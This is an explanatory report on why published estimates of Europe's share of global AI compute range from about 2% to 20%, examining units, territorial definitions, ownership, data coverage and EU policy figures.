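# Europe's share of global AI compute

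## What counts as AI compute, and what counts as Europe

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips specialised for training and running AI models. Most of these chips sit in large data centres, and researchers who have tried to locate them find about three quarters of the capacity in the United States. Europe's share of the global total is now routinely cited in EU industrial policy, but published values range from about 2% to about 20%.

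Newspapers usually print a figure between 2% and 20%. Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts Europe at about 5% and the United States at 75%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, traces the 2% to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that assumed this share for the whole world outside the United States and China. Figures near 20% cover data centres of every kind, including those that host e-mail and web shops. A very low share is plausible for chips that European firms own, and a high one for all servers located in Europe.

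Epoch AI is a research group that compiles public databases of AI chips, data centres and models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and sets targets. EuroHPC is the EU joint undertaking that buys and runs shared European supercomputers. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, wrote the 2024 report on European competitiveness. In September 2026 he put the EU's share of global AI compute at under 5%, according to a Chinese-language report by 冯 (2026), *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*.

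### The unit

Chips are the simplest thing to count, but they differ too much in performance for the count to mean much. In 2019 the leading AI system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with about 28,000 chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) equates Summit with fewer than 3,500 of Nvidia's H100, the chip that made up more than half of the performance in the paper's dataset by mid-2024. One H100 therefore does the work of about eight Summit chips, so counting chips overstates the share of any region that runs older machines.

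Counting operations removes that distortion but introduces another. FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second, depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, because chips process shorter numbers faster. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus, xAI's 200,000-chip system, at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) rates the same chip, the H100, at up to 4 × 10¹⁵. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the rate, and the manufacturer's top figure doubles it again by assuming that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. Using one rating for a European site and the other for the world total would make the site's share wrong by a factor of four.

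These are all peak rates from a data sheet. They don't account for the network between the chips, and Epoch AI notes that some clusters lack the networking that the most demanding AI work needs.

Many researchers now measure AI compute in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak 8-bit rate, without the zero-skipping, by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient but inexact, because the result depends on which precisions are compared. In their country comparison, Pilz and colleagues divide the rate at the lowest precision a chip supports by the H100's 8-bit rate, so a chip with no 8-bit mode scores half of what it would in a 16-bit comparison. Elsewhere in the paper they compare 16-bit rates for both chips,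 and they warn that the unit gives only a general sense of scale.

The choice between H100-equivalents and 16-bit FLOP/s hardly affects the EU's gap with the United States, but it changes the gap with China considerably. In the data, the American total is about 17 times the EU's in H100-equivalents and 16 times in 16-bit FLOP/s. China's total is 2.2 times the EU's in H100-equivalents and 3.4 times in 16-bit FLOP/s. China's lead is larger in 16-bit FLOP/s probably because more of its systems run on chips without an 8-bit mode.

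AI compute can also be measured in megawatts. Companies announce megawatt figures, grid operators need them, and they set an upper limit on what a site can hold whatever chips it uses, which is why Sieker calls power capacity an increasingly standard metric. But megawatts don't measure chip efficiency. Pilz and colleagues find that leading systems gained 34% a year in performance per watt, so a megawatt of 2025 hardware does roughly four times the work of a megawatt from 2020. Europe 2031 puts China at 11.5% of the world total in gigawatts but at about 5% in H100-equivalents. European and American sites use the same hardware, so the ratio between their shares is the same in either unit, but both shares are higher in H100-equivalents because China's is lower. A European share of 5% in gigawatts works out to about 5.4% in H100-equivalents.

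Converting between power and compute is even rougher for single sites. Colossus drew about 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other overhead. Sieker lists 60,000 H100-equivalents on 75 MW for a Finnish site of the cloud company Nebius, and 100,000 on 230 MW for Stargate Norway, a site that the cloud company Nscale planned for OpenAI. That is 800 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the Nebius site and about 435 at Stargate Norway. Some of the gap may be real, and some may come from announcements that give the number of chips rather than the H100-equivalents the table is meant to list.

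Mixing chip power with site power can also distort Europe's share. Epoch AI bases its power figures on the rated draw of the chips and estimates that a whole data centre draws about twice as much. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a world total of over 10 GW for January 2026. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centre capacity at about 30 GW at the start of the same year. Doubling Epoch AI's figure closes only part of that gap, so the two world estimates also disagree. If Europe has 5% of the 30 GW, it has 1.5 GW, but dividing that by Epoch AI's 10 GW would give it a 15% share.

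Counting all data centres, instead of only those that run AI, raises Europe's share the most. NS Energy's *Energy and AI*, a summary of findings by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives Europe 15% of the world's data centre electricity use in 2024, against 45% for the United States and 25% for China. Ordinary cloud servers have to be reasonably near their users, many of whom are in Europe, while AI chips are far more concentrated in the United States. The gap between the two counts can also change quickly. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months. The Commission nonetheless sets its target in data centre capacity, which it wants to triple by 2030, as Virkkunen (2026), the responsible executive vice-president, told the European Parliament.

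Other measures are sometimes used, such as the number of cloud regions (groups of large interconnected data centres) that have AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 132 such regions out of 225, spread over 33 countries. This count helps show which countries have none, but it cannot give a share of compute because it counts small and huge regions equally.

### The territory

"Europe" sometimes means the 27 member states of the EU and sometimes the whole continent, including Norway and the United Kingdom. *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) cites data from Pilz and colleagues for an EU share of 4.8% in March 2025. Europe 2031 cites the same research for a European share of 6–7% in early 2025. If both figures are right, countries outside the EU account for 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points, or a fifth to just under a third of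 the European total.

Sites outside the EU will continue to affect Europe's share. Stargate Norway and the 90 MW site that Nscale planned at Loughton, England, count towards Europe's total but not the EU's. The EU-only definition suits questions about EU law or EU money, because the Commission cannot speed up building permits in England. The wider definition makes more sense when asking whom Europeans could turn to if American supply stopped, and Shamir and Negele, who write about EU policy, assume cooperation with Norway and the United Kingdom.

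### Where the site stands, who owns it and who uses it

Most published shares count compute by where it is located. Pilz and colleagues do the same, but note that location doesn't determine who owns the compute or who can use it, since companies own sites abroad and customers can use many systems remotely through the cloud. For example, a chip in Sweden that Microsoft owns and rents to OpenAI is Swedish by location but American by owner and user.

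Epoch AI's ownership database would assign that chip to Microsoft, because it attributes compute rented by an AI developer to the cloud company. It does not track location, so it cannot be used to calculate the share of compute located in Europe. It does measure concentration among owners, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates use separately, but so far only for the largest American developers, so it has no comparable figure for European firms, whether they rent compute in Frankfurt or Virginia.

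*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who operates 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. These percentages cover the whole world outside the United States, not Europe alone. They are also rough, because the paper uses investment as a stand-in for compute and does not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total.

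Both readings persist because a state can claim legal jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues point out that both claims can apply to the same building, and that the users' home country may have a third. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, also considers the chip vendor's nationality. By that measure, Europe would have almost no AI compute.

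Counting by user probably lowers Europe's share as well. Draghi wrote in September 2026 that most of the data centres under construction in Europe serve American technology companies, and that Nscale sells most of its capacity to American buyers. Shamir and Negele argue that chips on European soil still give the EU bargaining power, even when the owner is foreign. They use "sovereign" for compute that the EU or its member states own, and "domestic" for compute within Europe that private companies own.

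### Existing and planned sites

Lists of European AI projects often include both running sites and sites that have only been announced. Epoch AI has less confidence in planned systems, and Sieker warns that many entries in the brief's table are still at the announcement stage. Totals also change as plans shift. An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast put European capacity at over 17 GW by 2031, and the published version puts it at almost 21 GW. A few sites account for much of such totals, with AI World attributing more than half of planned capacity to the ten largest of the 101 publicly known European projects it tracks.

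Planned capacity should be compared with projected world capacity. The planned 21 GW would be 70% of the 30 GW that the world had at the start of 2026, but only a little under 6% of the about 370 GW that Europe 2031 projects worldwide by 2031.

### One site, counted seven ways

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in an EU state. The site draws 120 MW, half for ordinary cloud servers and half for AI chips. At 1.5 kW per chip, the AI half runs 40,000 H100s. The company rents 32,000 of them to an American AI developer and 8,000 to European firms. It has also announced a second hall with 80,000 more.

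In this invented example, the EU has another 160,000 H100s, all with European owners and users, and no European firm owns or rents chips abroad. Norway and the United Kingdom together have 60,000. The world total, including this site, is 4 million.

| What the count covers | Added by the site | European total | World total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centre capacity in the EU | 120 MW | 3,000 MW | 20,000 MW | 15% |
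| AI chips in the EU | 40,000 | 200,000 | 4,000,000 | 5.0% |
| AI chips in the EU, Norway and the UK | 40,000 | 260,000 | 4,000,000 | 6.5% |
| AI chips with EU owners | 0 | 160,000 | 4,000,000 | 4.0% |
| AI chips with EU users | 8,000 | 168,000 | 4,000,000 | 4.2% |
| AI chips in the EU, with the second hall | 120,000 | 280,000 | 4,080,000 | 6.9% |
| The same, with everyone else's plans too | 120,000 | 280,000 | 8,000,000 | 3.5% |

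Every row describes the same building, but the last two include a hall that does not exist yet. If the 40,000 chips were an older model with half the speed and the same power draw, the first row would stay at 15%, but the EU's share in H100-equivalents would fall from 5% to about 4.5%.

### Questions to ask of a quoted share

Real figures cause the same confusion. Someone who quotes 15% for Europe could mean its part of the world's data centre electricity. The same number is roughly what European providers hold of Europe's own market for cloud and AI computing, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. It is also the share of global AI compute that a coalition including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to reach by 2030, as Stanciuc (2026) reported for the technology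 news site The Next Web. A few questions sort most cases out:

1. Does the figure cover AI chips only, or every server in every data centre?
2. What is the unit? For FLOP/s and H100-equivalents, at what precision? For megawatts, is it the power of the chips or of the whole site?
3. Does the world total use the same unit, the same definition and the same date as the European one?
4. Is it the EU, or Europe with Norway and the United Kingdom?
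5. Does a site belong to the country where it stands, to the owner's country or to the users'?
6. Are all the sites running, or does the count include announcements? Is the figure perhaps a target?
7. How old are the data, and what fraction of all existing capacity did the researchers find?

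## How researchers arrive at a few percent

Several of the shares quoted so far come from one list of GPU clusters, which are large sets of AI chips networked to work together. Pilz and colleagues compiled the list for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and Epoch AI maintained it until March 2026. The EU has a little under 5% of the compute on the list. But the list covers only a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI compute, so the EU's figure depends on how evenly the researchers found clusters across regions.

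### From a web search to a national total

No complete register of AI clusters existed, so the researchers searched for them. They ran Google queries such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" for each 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025, plus a query for each country and year. GPT-4o, a language model, extracted system names and chip counts from the articles, and people checked every candidate. The researchers also took entries from the Top500, a supercomputer ranking based on voluntary submissions, and from the websites of companies that rent out chips.

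To qualify, a cluster had to be on a single campus, use chips suited to training AI models, and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when the cluster started up. In June 2023 the leading system, Frontier at Oak Ridge, had the performance of about 14,600 H100s, so a new cluster needed about 146. By March 2025 Colossus led with 200,000 chips, and the threshold had risen to 2,000. A European start-up that switched on 1,000 H100s would have made the list in June 2023 but not in March 2025.

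The number of chips often comes from the owner. For Top500 machines, the researchers calculated it from the number of processor cores. Where a company had announced only megawatts, they sometimes estimated the chips from the power. The cloud company Sesterce, for example, planned two sites in eastern France with a combined 600 MW and 500,000 chips. Epoch AI concluded that the two numbers were inconsistent, relied on the power figure and entered 150,000 chips per site, 40% fewer in total than Sesterce had announced. Neither site was running, so neither affects the shares below. When an owner hasn't published what a cluster cost, Epoch AI estimates the cost from the number of chips.

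The researchers calculated each cluster's performance by multiplying its number of chips by the peak rate on the data sheet, without the doubling that applies when chips skip zeros. They then added up the clusters in each country, whoever owned them, to get national totals. They left out planned and doubtful systems, which left 470 for the country shares, including some from before 2019.

| Location, March 2025 | H100-equivalents on the list | 16-bit FLOP/s on the list | Share of 16-bit total |
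|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | about 75% |
| China | 110,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | about 15% |
| European Union | 50,000 | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | about 4.6% |
| All other countries | | about 6 × 10¹⁹ | about 5% |

The first three rows of totals and the American and Chinese percentages come from Pilz and colleagues. The EU's percentage is calculated from those figures. If 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s is 75% of the total, the total is about 1.2 × 10²¹, and the EU has 4.6% of that. This is close to the 4.8% that Shamir and Negele cite, and "under 5%" describes the list fairly. The decimal place means little because the inputs are rounded.

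Norway and the United Kingdom are in the last row with Japan, India, South Korea, the Gulf states and everyone else, so together they can have at most about 5%. The gap of one to two percentage points between the EU and European figures discussed earlier is well within that limit. Epoch AI's public file lists every cluster outside China with its country, so anyone who needs separate figures for the two countries can add up each one's clusters.

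A few machines can shift a share like this. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, shows the EU's share rising from 8% in October 2020 to 11% in November, as the EU's listed capacity grew by half and the world's by a fifth. The world total was much smaller then, but Pilz and colleagues still warned in 2025 that adding a single system could change the distribution significantly.

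### What the list misses

The researchers estimated their coverage by comparing the list with chip production. The list contained about 10% of the relevant chips made in 2023 and 2024, and about 15% of those that the largest companies held at the start of 2025. Coverage varied widely by company, with about half of Meta's compute included but none of Apple's.

Low coverage doesn't bias a share by itself. If the researchers had found 15% of the compute in every country, all the shares would be right. The error comes from finding a larger fraction in one region than in the rest of the world. To correct for it, divide the EU's listed compute by the EU's coverage, and the world's listed compute by the overall coverage:

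true share = observed share × (overall coverage ÷ EU coverage)

For an observed share of 5%, the results are:

| EU coverage | True share if overall coverage is 10% | if it is 15% | if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 6.7% | 10% | 13.3% |
| 15% | 3.3% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 30% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.3% |

Nobody has published a measurement of the EU's coverage. Epoch AI believes the distribution is broadly representative, which amounts to assuming that EU coverage is close to the overall figure. Pilz and colleagues also checked their country data against other sources and consider them likely to be robust. This is convincing for the comparison with the United States, because coverage would have to be about 17 times worse in the EU than in the United States to close the gap. It is much less reassuring on whether the EU has 3% or 7%.

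These estimates are more likely to overstate the EU's share than to understate it. Governments announce their supercomputers and submit them to rankings, while cloud companies have reasons to keep the size of their clusters vague. Pilz and colleagues say their data probably covers government systems much better than industry's. Public machines made up only about 15% of the listed performance worldwide in 2025, but their share of the European total is probably larger, since EuroHPC has bought several and the companies with the biggest clusters are American. Google's TPUs are also badly covered, because Google uses them internally and publishes little about where they are.

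A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the researchers found 60% of all public compute and about 13% of the rest, for an overall coverage of 15%, and that half of the EU's listed compute is public. The EU's true share would then be 3.2%, not 4.6%.

Two other gaps in the list, however, may make Europe's share look too low. The 1% threshold excludes small clusters, which may well make up a larger part of the total in Europe than in the United States. The American cloud companies that say little about their sites at home also have data centres in Europe, so some of the missing chips are in places like Dublin or Frankfurt. Neither effect is easy to quantify. Based on the list, a true EU share of 3% to 5% in March 2025 seems most plausible, but 7% would not be shocking.

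### The databases that replaced it

Epoch AI has now retired the list and refers readers to a database that it launched in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. To build the database, researchers look for large data center sites in company announcements, news and satellite images, then estimate each site's power from what they can see in the images or find in building permits.

Cooling equipment is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers count the cooling units outside a building, estimate each unit's capacity from its type and fans, and derive the power available to the computers. They estimated 210.5 MW for a Google building in Omaha from its seven cooling towers, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Their estimates are usually less accurate, though about 80% should be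 within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some Amazon buildings have no visible cooling fans to count.

The researchers next convert power into a number of chips. If nobody has disclosed the hardware, they infer it from what the owner was buying in the previous quarter. To allow for the power used by other equipment, they count each kilowatt of chip power as 1.74 kW for chips other than Nvidia's. A hall with 100 MW for its computers would hold about 57,000 of these chips if each used one kilowatt. The researchers then convert the number of chips into the site's compute in H100-equivalents.

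Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the database's first 13 sites, all American, held about 15% of the world's compute. By 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46%, though the 90% confidence interval ran from 30% to 79%. It then had 99 sites with 15.7 GW for computers, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. The five largest sites were all in the United States.

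However, the new database is less suitable than the old list for estimating Europe's share. Most of its sites are American, and Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States to balance the coverage. Europe's share of the database total would therefore mostly reflect how far the search had got. The database also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Europe has many sites of that size. The database can't yet provide a usable figure for Europe's share, but it helps to estimate the global total.

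Epoch AI last published a world total as a round number in January 2026, when The Decoder reported more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That figure is far out of date. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a slower rate of 2.5-fold a year for the compute sold per quarter since 2024. At these rates, eleven months of growth would bring the total to between 35 and 45 million by December 2026.

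The data centre database supports this range. Its five largest sites have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. If the other sites were as efficient, all 99 together would have about 17 million H100-equivalents. If the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, the world total would be about 37 million. One percent of that would be close to 400,000, eight times what the list showed for the whole EU in March 2025.

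Epoch AI's second replacement uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips end up, so it does not depend on owners announcing their clusters. Epoch AI last updated these data on 12 November 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the compute and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself.

These two figures leave about 18% for all other countries, compared with about 10% on the old list, so Europe's share is at most about 18%. If the EU had about half of this remainder, as it did on the old list, its share would be about 9%. But there is no good reason to expect that the proportion has held, since Malaysia, India and the Gulf states have all been building large sites. Still, the larger remainder is a reason not to be too confident that the old list overstated Europe's share.

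Customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with large-scale smuggling. Chips that officially stay in one country but move on to another inflate the first country's share unless researchers correct for them. This probably matters less for Europe than for South-East Asia.

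### Europe 2031's count of sites

Europe 2031 takes a more direct approach and lists existing and announced AI data centres of 10 MW or more in Europe, including Norway and the United Kingdom. At 1.5 kW per chip, 10 MW is enough for about 6,700 H100s, so the list includes many sites too small for Epoch AI's new database. The total comes to about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. The list is not a fully independent check on Epoch AI, because Epoch AI's old cluster list was one of its sources.

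Europe 2031 assumes its best-known number, a current European share of about 5%, as a decline from the 6–7% of early 2025, rather than deriving it from this count. The count implies a lower share. The forecast has about 30 GW of AI data centres worldwide at the start of 2026 and growth of about 2.2-fold a year, which makes roughly 66 GW by the end of the year. Europe's 2 GW in December would be 3% of that. The share comes to 6.7% only if Europe's December capacity is divided by the world's January capacity.

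Epoch AI's data allow another estimate. If the 20.4 GW at its 99 sites is 46% of the world total, the total is about 44 GW and Europe has 4.5% of it. The confidence interval for the 46% figure gives Europe a range of 3% to 8%. The estimate is rough because the 46% refers to compute, not power, and the European power figures come from announcements that don't always specify what they include. The EU's share would be smaller, because much of Europe's current capacity is in the Nordic countries and some of that is in Norway, which is outside the EU.

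After 2026 the forecast depends increasingly on assumptions. Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028 and falls back to slightly above 5% in 2031, when the rest of the world outside the United States and China has about 11%. For the European figures, Europe 2031 assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. It acknowledges that some projects will fail and that others are not public yet, and expects these errors to partly cancel out, though there is no particular reason they should be similar in size.

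France alone accounts for the increase in the 2031 total since the Europe 2031 draft. Its capacity rose by about 3.5 GW, which took its share of European capacity from 24% to 37%. The estimate for the end of 2026 fell from 2.3 GW to 2 GW.

The world total of about 370 GW in 2031 is also a projection. It builds on work by the AI Futures Project and assumes that growth will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. Europe 2031 checks the projection against the supply of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. About 700 such machines could in theory produce chips for 780–870 GW from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went to AI, that would be 390–430 GW, so the projection is physically possible, though not necessarily likely.

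Europe 2031 also describes a future where Europe has 15% of the world's AI compute in 2031. This figure is the goal of an ambitious policy in the scenario's epilogue and is not derived from the list of sites. Most of the extra capacity would not open until 2030 or 2031. The forecast assumes that chip factories are already running close to their limit, so Europe would gain mainly at the expense of the United States, whose share would drop by about nine percentage points.

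The AI Futures Project's 2% for everyone outside the United States and China is what remains after subtracting those two countries' shares. According to the draft, the project puts 87% of the world's AI compute in the United States in 2026 and 11% in China. By the end of the decade, the two shares add up to almost 100%. Some data supports the Chinese figure, which is close to the gigawatt share that Europe 2031 takes from Epoch AI's ownership database. The draft mentions no count of sites for the American figure. Europe 2031 rejects that figure because it doesn't expect all Western compute to be in the United States.

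A 2% share for everywhere outside the United States and China is almost certainly too low as an estimate of where chips are located. That would be 0.6 GW at the start of 2026, or 1.3 GW at the end of the year if the world total reaches 66 GW. Europe 2031 counts about 2 GW for Europe alone. The import data, which don't rely on a list of sites, give the rest of the world about nine times as much as the AI Futures Project does.

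## What the Draghi report and the Commission measured

EU policy documents rarely use the estimates described so far. They give figures for cloud sales, supercomputers, chips per site and megawatts instead. The best-known official share, 20%, covers data centres of every kind.

### The Draghi report, September 2024

Draghi's figure of under 5% dates from September 2026. His 2024 report, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, gives no European share of AI compute in its pages on computing and AI.

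The closest figure in the Draghi report to a share of AI compute is a share of cloud sales. The report put EU cloud providers at under 16% of the European market in 2021 and the three largest American providers at 65%. These are shares of revenue in one market, grouped by the seller's nationality rather than by where the chips are. The 16% figure also somewhat overstates the position of European firms, because most of them depended on hosting or reselling the American providers' more advanced services.

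Draghi was much more positive about supercomputers. He wrote that the EU had a strong international position, with three of the world's top ten: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. Scientists had been their main users. He wanted EuroHPC to add capacity for training AI models and to offer computing time to start-ups in exchange for equity or royalties. He also proposed an "EU Cloud and AI Development Act", a name the Commission later adopted for its own bill.

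To show that Europe was weak in AI, Draghi reported that venture capitalists invested about $8 billion in AI in the EU in 2023, against $68 billion in the United States, and that 73% of the foundation models developed since 2017 were American. The case for public AI compute therefore rested on both Europe's strength in supercomputers and its shortage of private capital.

### Why a high supercomputer ranking says little about AI compute

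The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by High Performance Linpack, a benchmark that times a machine as it solves a very large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Many scientific simulations need that precision. AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which chips process faster, though the speedup varies by chip. An H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second at 64 bits, a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate.

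The TOP500 (2026) list of November 2026 puts LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, first with 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *China's LineShine Tops TOP500, Becomes World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2026), it runs entirely on conventional processors, without the graphics chips that most AI developers use. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) counts 276 systems with accelerators such as graphics chips in June, which leaves 224 without any.

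By number of systems alone, Europe looks almost equal to the United States on the TOP500 list. The Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) counts about 154 systems in Europe, including Britain, and 162 in the United States. Germany's JUPITER is among the five fastest.

But the whole list is small compared with the world's AI compute. The Next Platform (2025) put the combined performance of all 500 machines at 22.16 exaflop/s in November 2025. About 330,000 H100s could match that at their 64-bit peak, but machines don't reach their peak in the test, so it might take perhaps 500,000 in practice. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If all 500 machines were built from H100s, a continent that owned every one of them would have had 2% or 3% of the world's AI compute.

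The largest AI clusters are missing because their owners don't have to enter them. At the same rate per chip, Colossus would have a 64-bit peak of about 13 exaflop/s, six times LineShine's score. If xAI entered Colossus, it would probably lead by a wide margin.

### The AI Continent Action Plan and the gigafactories, 2025

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced InvestAI at a summit in Paris, where she argued that global leadership in AI was "still up for grabs" (Euronews, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published on 9 April, explains the reasoning more fully and makes a different case for each programme.

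In its case for the AI Factories, the Commission cited the high world rankings of EuroHPC's supercomputers LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5. It argued that start-ups and researchers needed easier access to such machines, and more machines designed for AI.

The case for gigafactories is based on the number of chips at each site. The best AI Factories would have up to 25,000 advanced AI chips, and the Commission expected the next generation of models to need sites with more than 100,000. Developers train a large model on many chips networked together, so a continent could have many chips spread across small clusters and still have no site where a large model could be trained. This argument applies equally whether Europe has 2% or 20% of the world's AI compute.

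The Commission relied on chips per site again in July 2025, when it proposed the legal changes needed for the gigafactories. It prepared no impact assessment for that proposal, though one would have been the natural place to quantify the shortage.

The plan compares the EU with the rest of the world only in its passage on cloud and data centres. The Commission wrote that the EU "lags behind the US and China in terms of available data centre capacity". It gave no percentage but set a goal of at least tripling EU capacity within five to seven years.

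The consultation on the planned Cloud and AI Development Act, which opened on the same day, brought in figures specific to AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, cited Epoch AI's figures for the EU and US shares of global AI compute. Shamir and Negele of RAND asked the Commission to set its targets as a percentage of global AI compute instead of a multiple of current European data centre capacity. The Commission received both submissions before it wrote its proposal.

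### Where the 20% comes from

The Commission published the proposal on 3 June 2026. The accompanying *Impact Assessment Report* (European Commission, 2026) puts the EU's share of the world's installed data centre capacity in 2025 at 20% and the United States' share at 42%. It estimates EU capacity at 12.4 GW. Neither its description of the problem nor its monitoring plan gives a share of AI compute. The *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (European Commission, 2026) only describes capacity as "limited".

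Two weeks later, the European Commission gave the same 20% and 42% in an annex to its *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026), the annual review of the EU's digital targets, and rounded EU capacity to 12 GW. It used the figures there to urge member states to set up zones where data centres get faster permits. Both documents draw on one study by the consultancy Technopolis and five partners, so their figures are not independent estimates. The Commission requested the study in 2024 and released it on 11 August 2026, according to the page for the European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026), so readers could not use it to check the 20% in June.

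Technopolis and its partners started from Data Center Map, an online directory of commercial sites, then added sites from a survey and the publicly known sites of the big cloud companies. They left out data centres that companies and public bodies run for themselves, including most dedicated supercomputing facilities. The 12 GW therefore largely excludes the machines that Draghi praised. The European Commission notes, however, that its country chart, which uses the study's data, also includes capacity planned for the near future. It acknowledges that differences in definitions, metrics and scope make precise comparisons difficult.

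The endnote for the 20% in the impact assessment also cites *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI*, a Groupe d'études géopolitiques policy paper dated 10 February 2025. The paper gives Europe 18% of the world's data centre capacity and the United States 37%, citing the consultancy McKinsey. A few lines earlier, it gives Europe 4–5% of the world's AI compute, citing a March 2024 article by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

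One can reasonably defend the Commission's choice because the Act covers cloud services as well as AI, and the impact assessment defines AI computing services as those for running models, not training them. A bank in Warsaw that wants quick responses from its software benefits from ordinary servers nearby. But running large models also takes AI chips, and ordinary servers are of little help with that.

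Measuring data centre capacity rather than AI compute also makes the gap with the United States look much smaller. The US has about twice the EU's data centre capacity, but it had about 16 times the EU's AI compute on Epoch AI's old list.

### From 20% to a few percent

The Groupe d'études géopolitiques paper has the numbers needed to connect the two shares. It puts the world's data centres at 49 GW in 2023, of which 5 GW was for AI, and Europe's at 10 GW, of which 0.25 GW was for AI. Europe had 20% of everything and 5% of the AI part, because AI took up 10% of capacity worldwide but only 2.5% in Europe:

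share of AI capacity = share of all capacity × (AI fraction in Europe ÷ AI fraction worldwide)

5% = 20% × (2.5% ÷ 10%)

The Commission's figures of 12.4 GW of EU data centre capacity and a 20% world share imply a world total of 62 GW. The estimates discussed earlier put the world's AI data centres at about 20 to 30 GW in January 2026. A 5% share of that would give the EU 1 to 1.5 GW for AI, or 8% to 12% of its own data centre capacity, compared with a third to a half worldwide. So a 20% share of all data centres and a 5% share of AI compute can both be true.

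However, the 62 GW is probably too low. The American share of 42% would be 26 GW. If the United States has three quarters of the world's AI data centres, those account for 15 to 22 GW of that, leaving 4 to 11 GW for all other American servers. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques paper gives nearly 20 GW for those other servers in 2023, and it is unlikely that so much of that capacity has closed since.

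Just before the 20% figure, the European Commission's impact assessment gives another comparison that puts American capacity in 2022 at 12 MW per 100,000 people, or about 40 GW for the whole country. American capacity can't have fallen from 40 to 26 GW during a data centre boom, so at least one of the figures is wrong or measures something else.

Consultants' estimates of the world total are higher. *Sovereign AI* (Schaubroeck, 2026), a McKinsey presentation, puts global demand at 82 GW in 2025, and Roland Berger's *Data center study 2026* (2026) puts installed capacity at roughly 90 GW. The EU's 12.4 GW would be 15% of the first and 14% of the second. These shares may be slightly low, because the larger totals could include company-run sites that Technopolis left out. But a share of about 15% looks more likely than 20%, because Roland Berger's own figure for Europe is 13%, according to Data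 Centre Review's *Europe’s share of global data centre capacity set to fall by 2030* (2026), and the IEA's figure is 15% of electricity use.

The estimates differ more for 2030. Roland Berger expects Europe's share to fall to around 10%. The European Commission expects the EU's share to rise to 23% even without the Act, and set a target of at least 25%. The 23% is 28 GW in the EU out of a world total of 122 GW, which the Commission took from a Goldman Sachs forecast. In Schaubroeck's middle scenario, the world total for 2030 is about 220 GW, and 28 GW would be only 13% of that.

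Schaubroeck expects AI to account for about 70% of all capacity in 2030. If this holds for the Commission's world total too, and the EU has 30% of the remaining capacity, roughly what the Commission's figures imply today, then the EU would need about 20% of the world's AI capacity to reach 23% overall. On these assumptions, the baseline implies that the EU's share of AI compute will quadruple in about five years.

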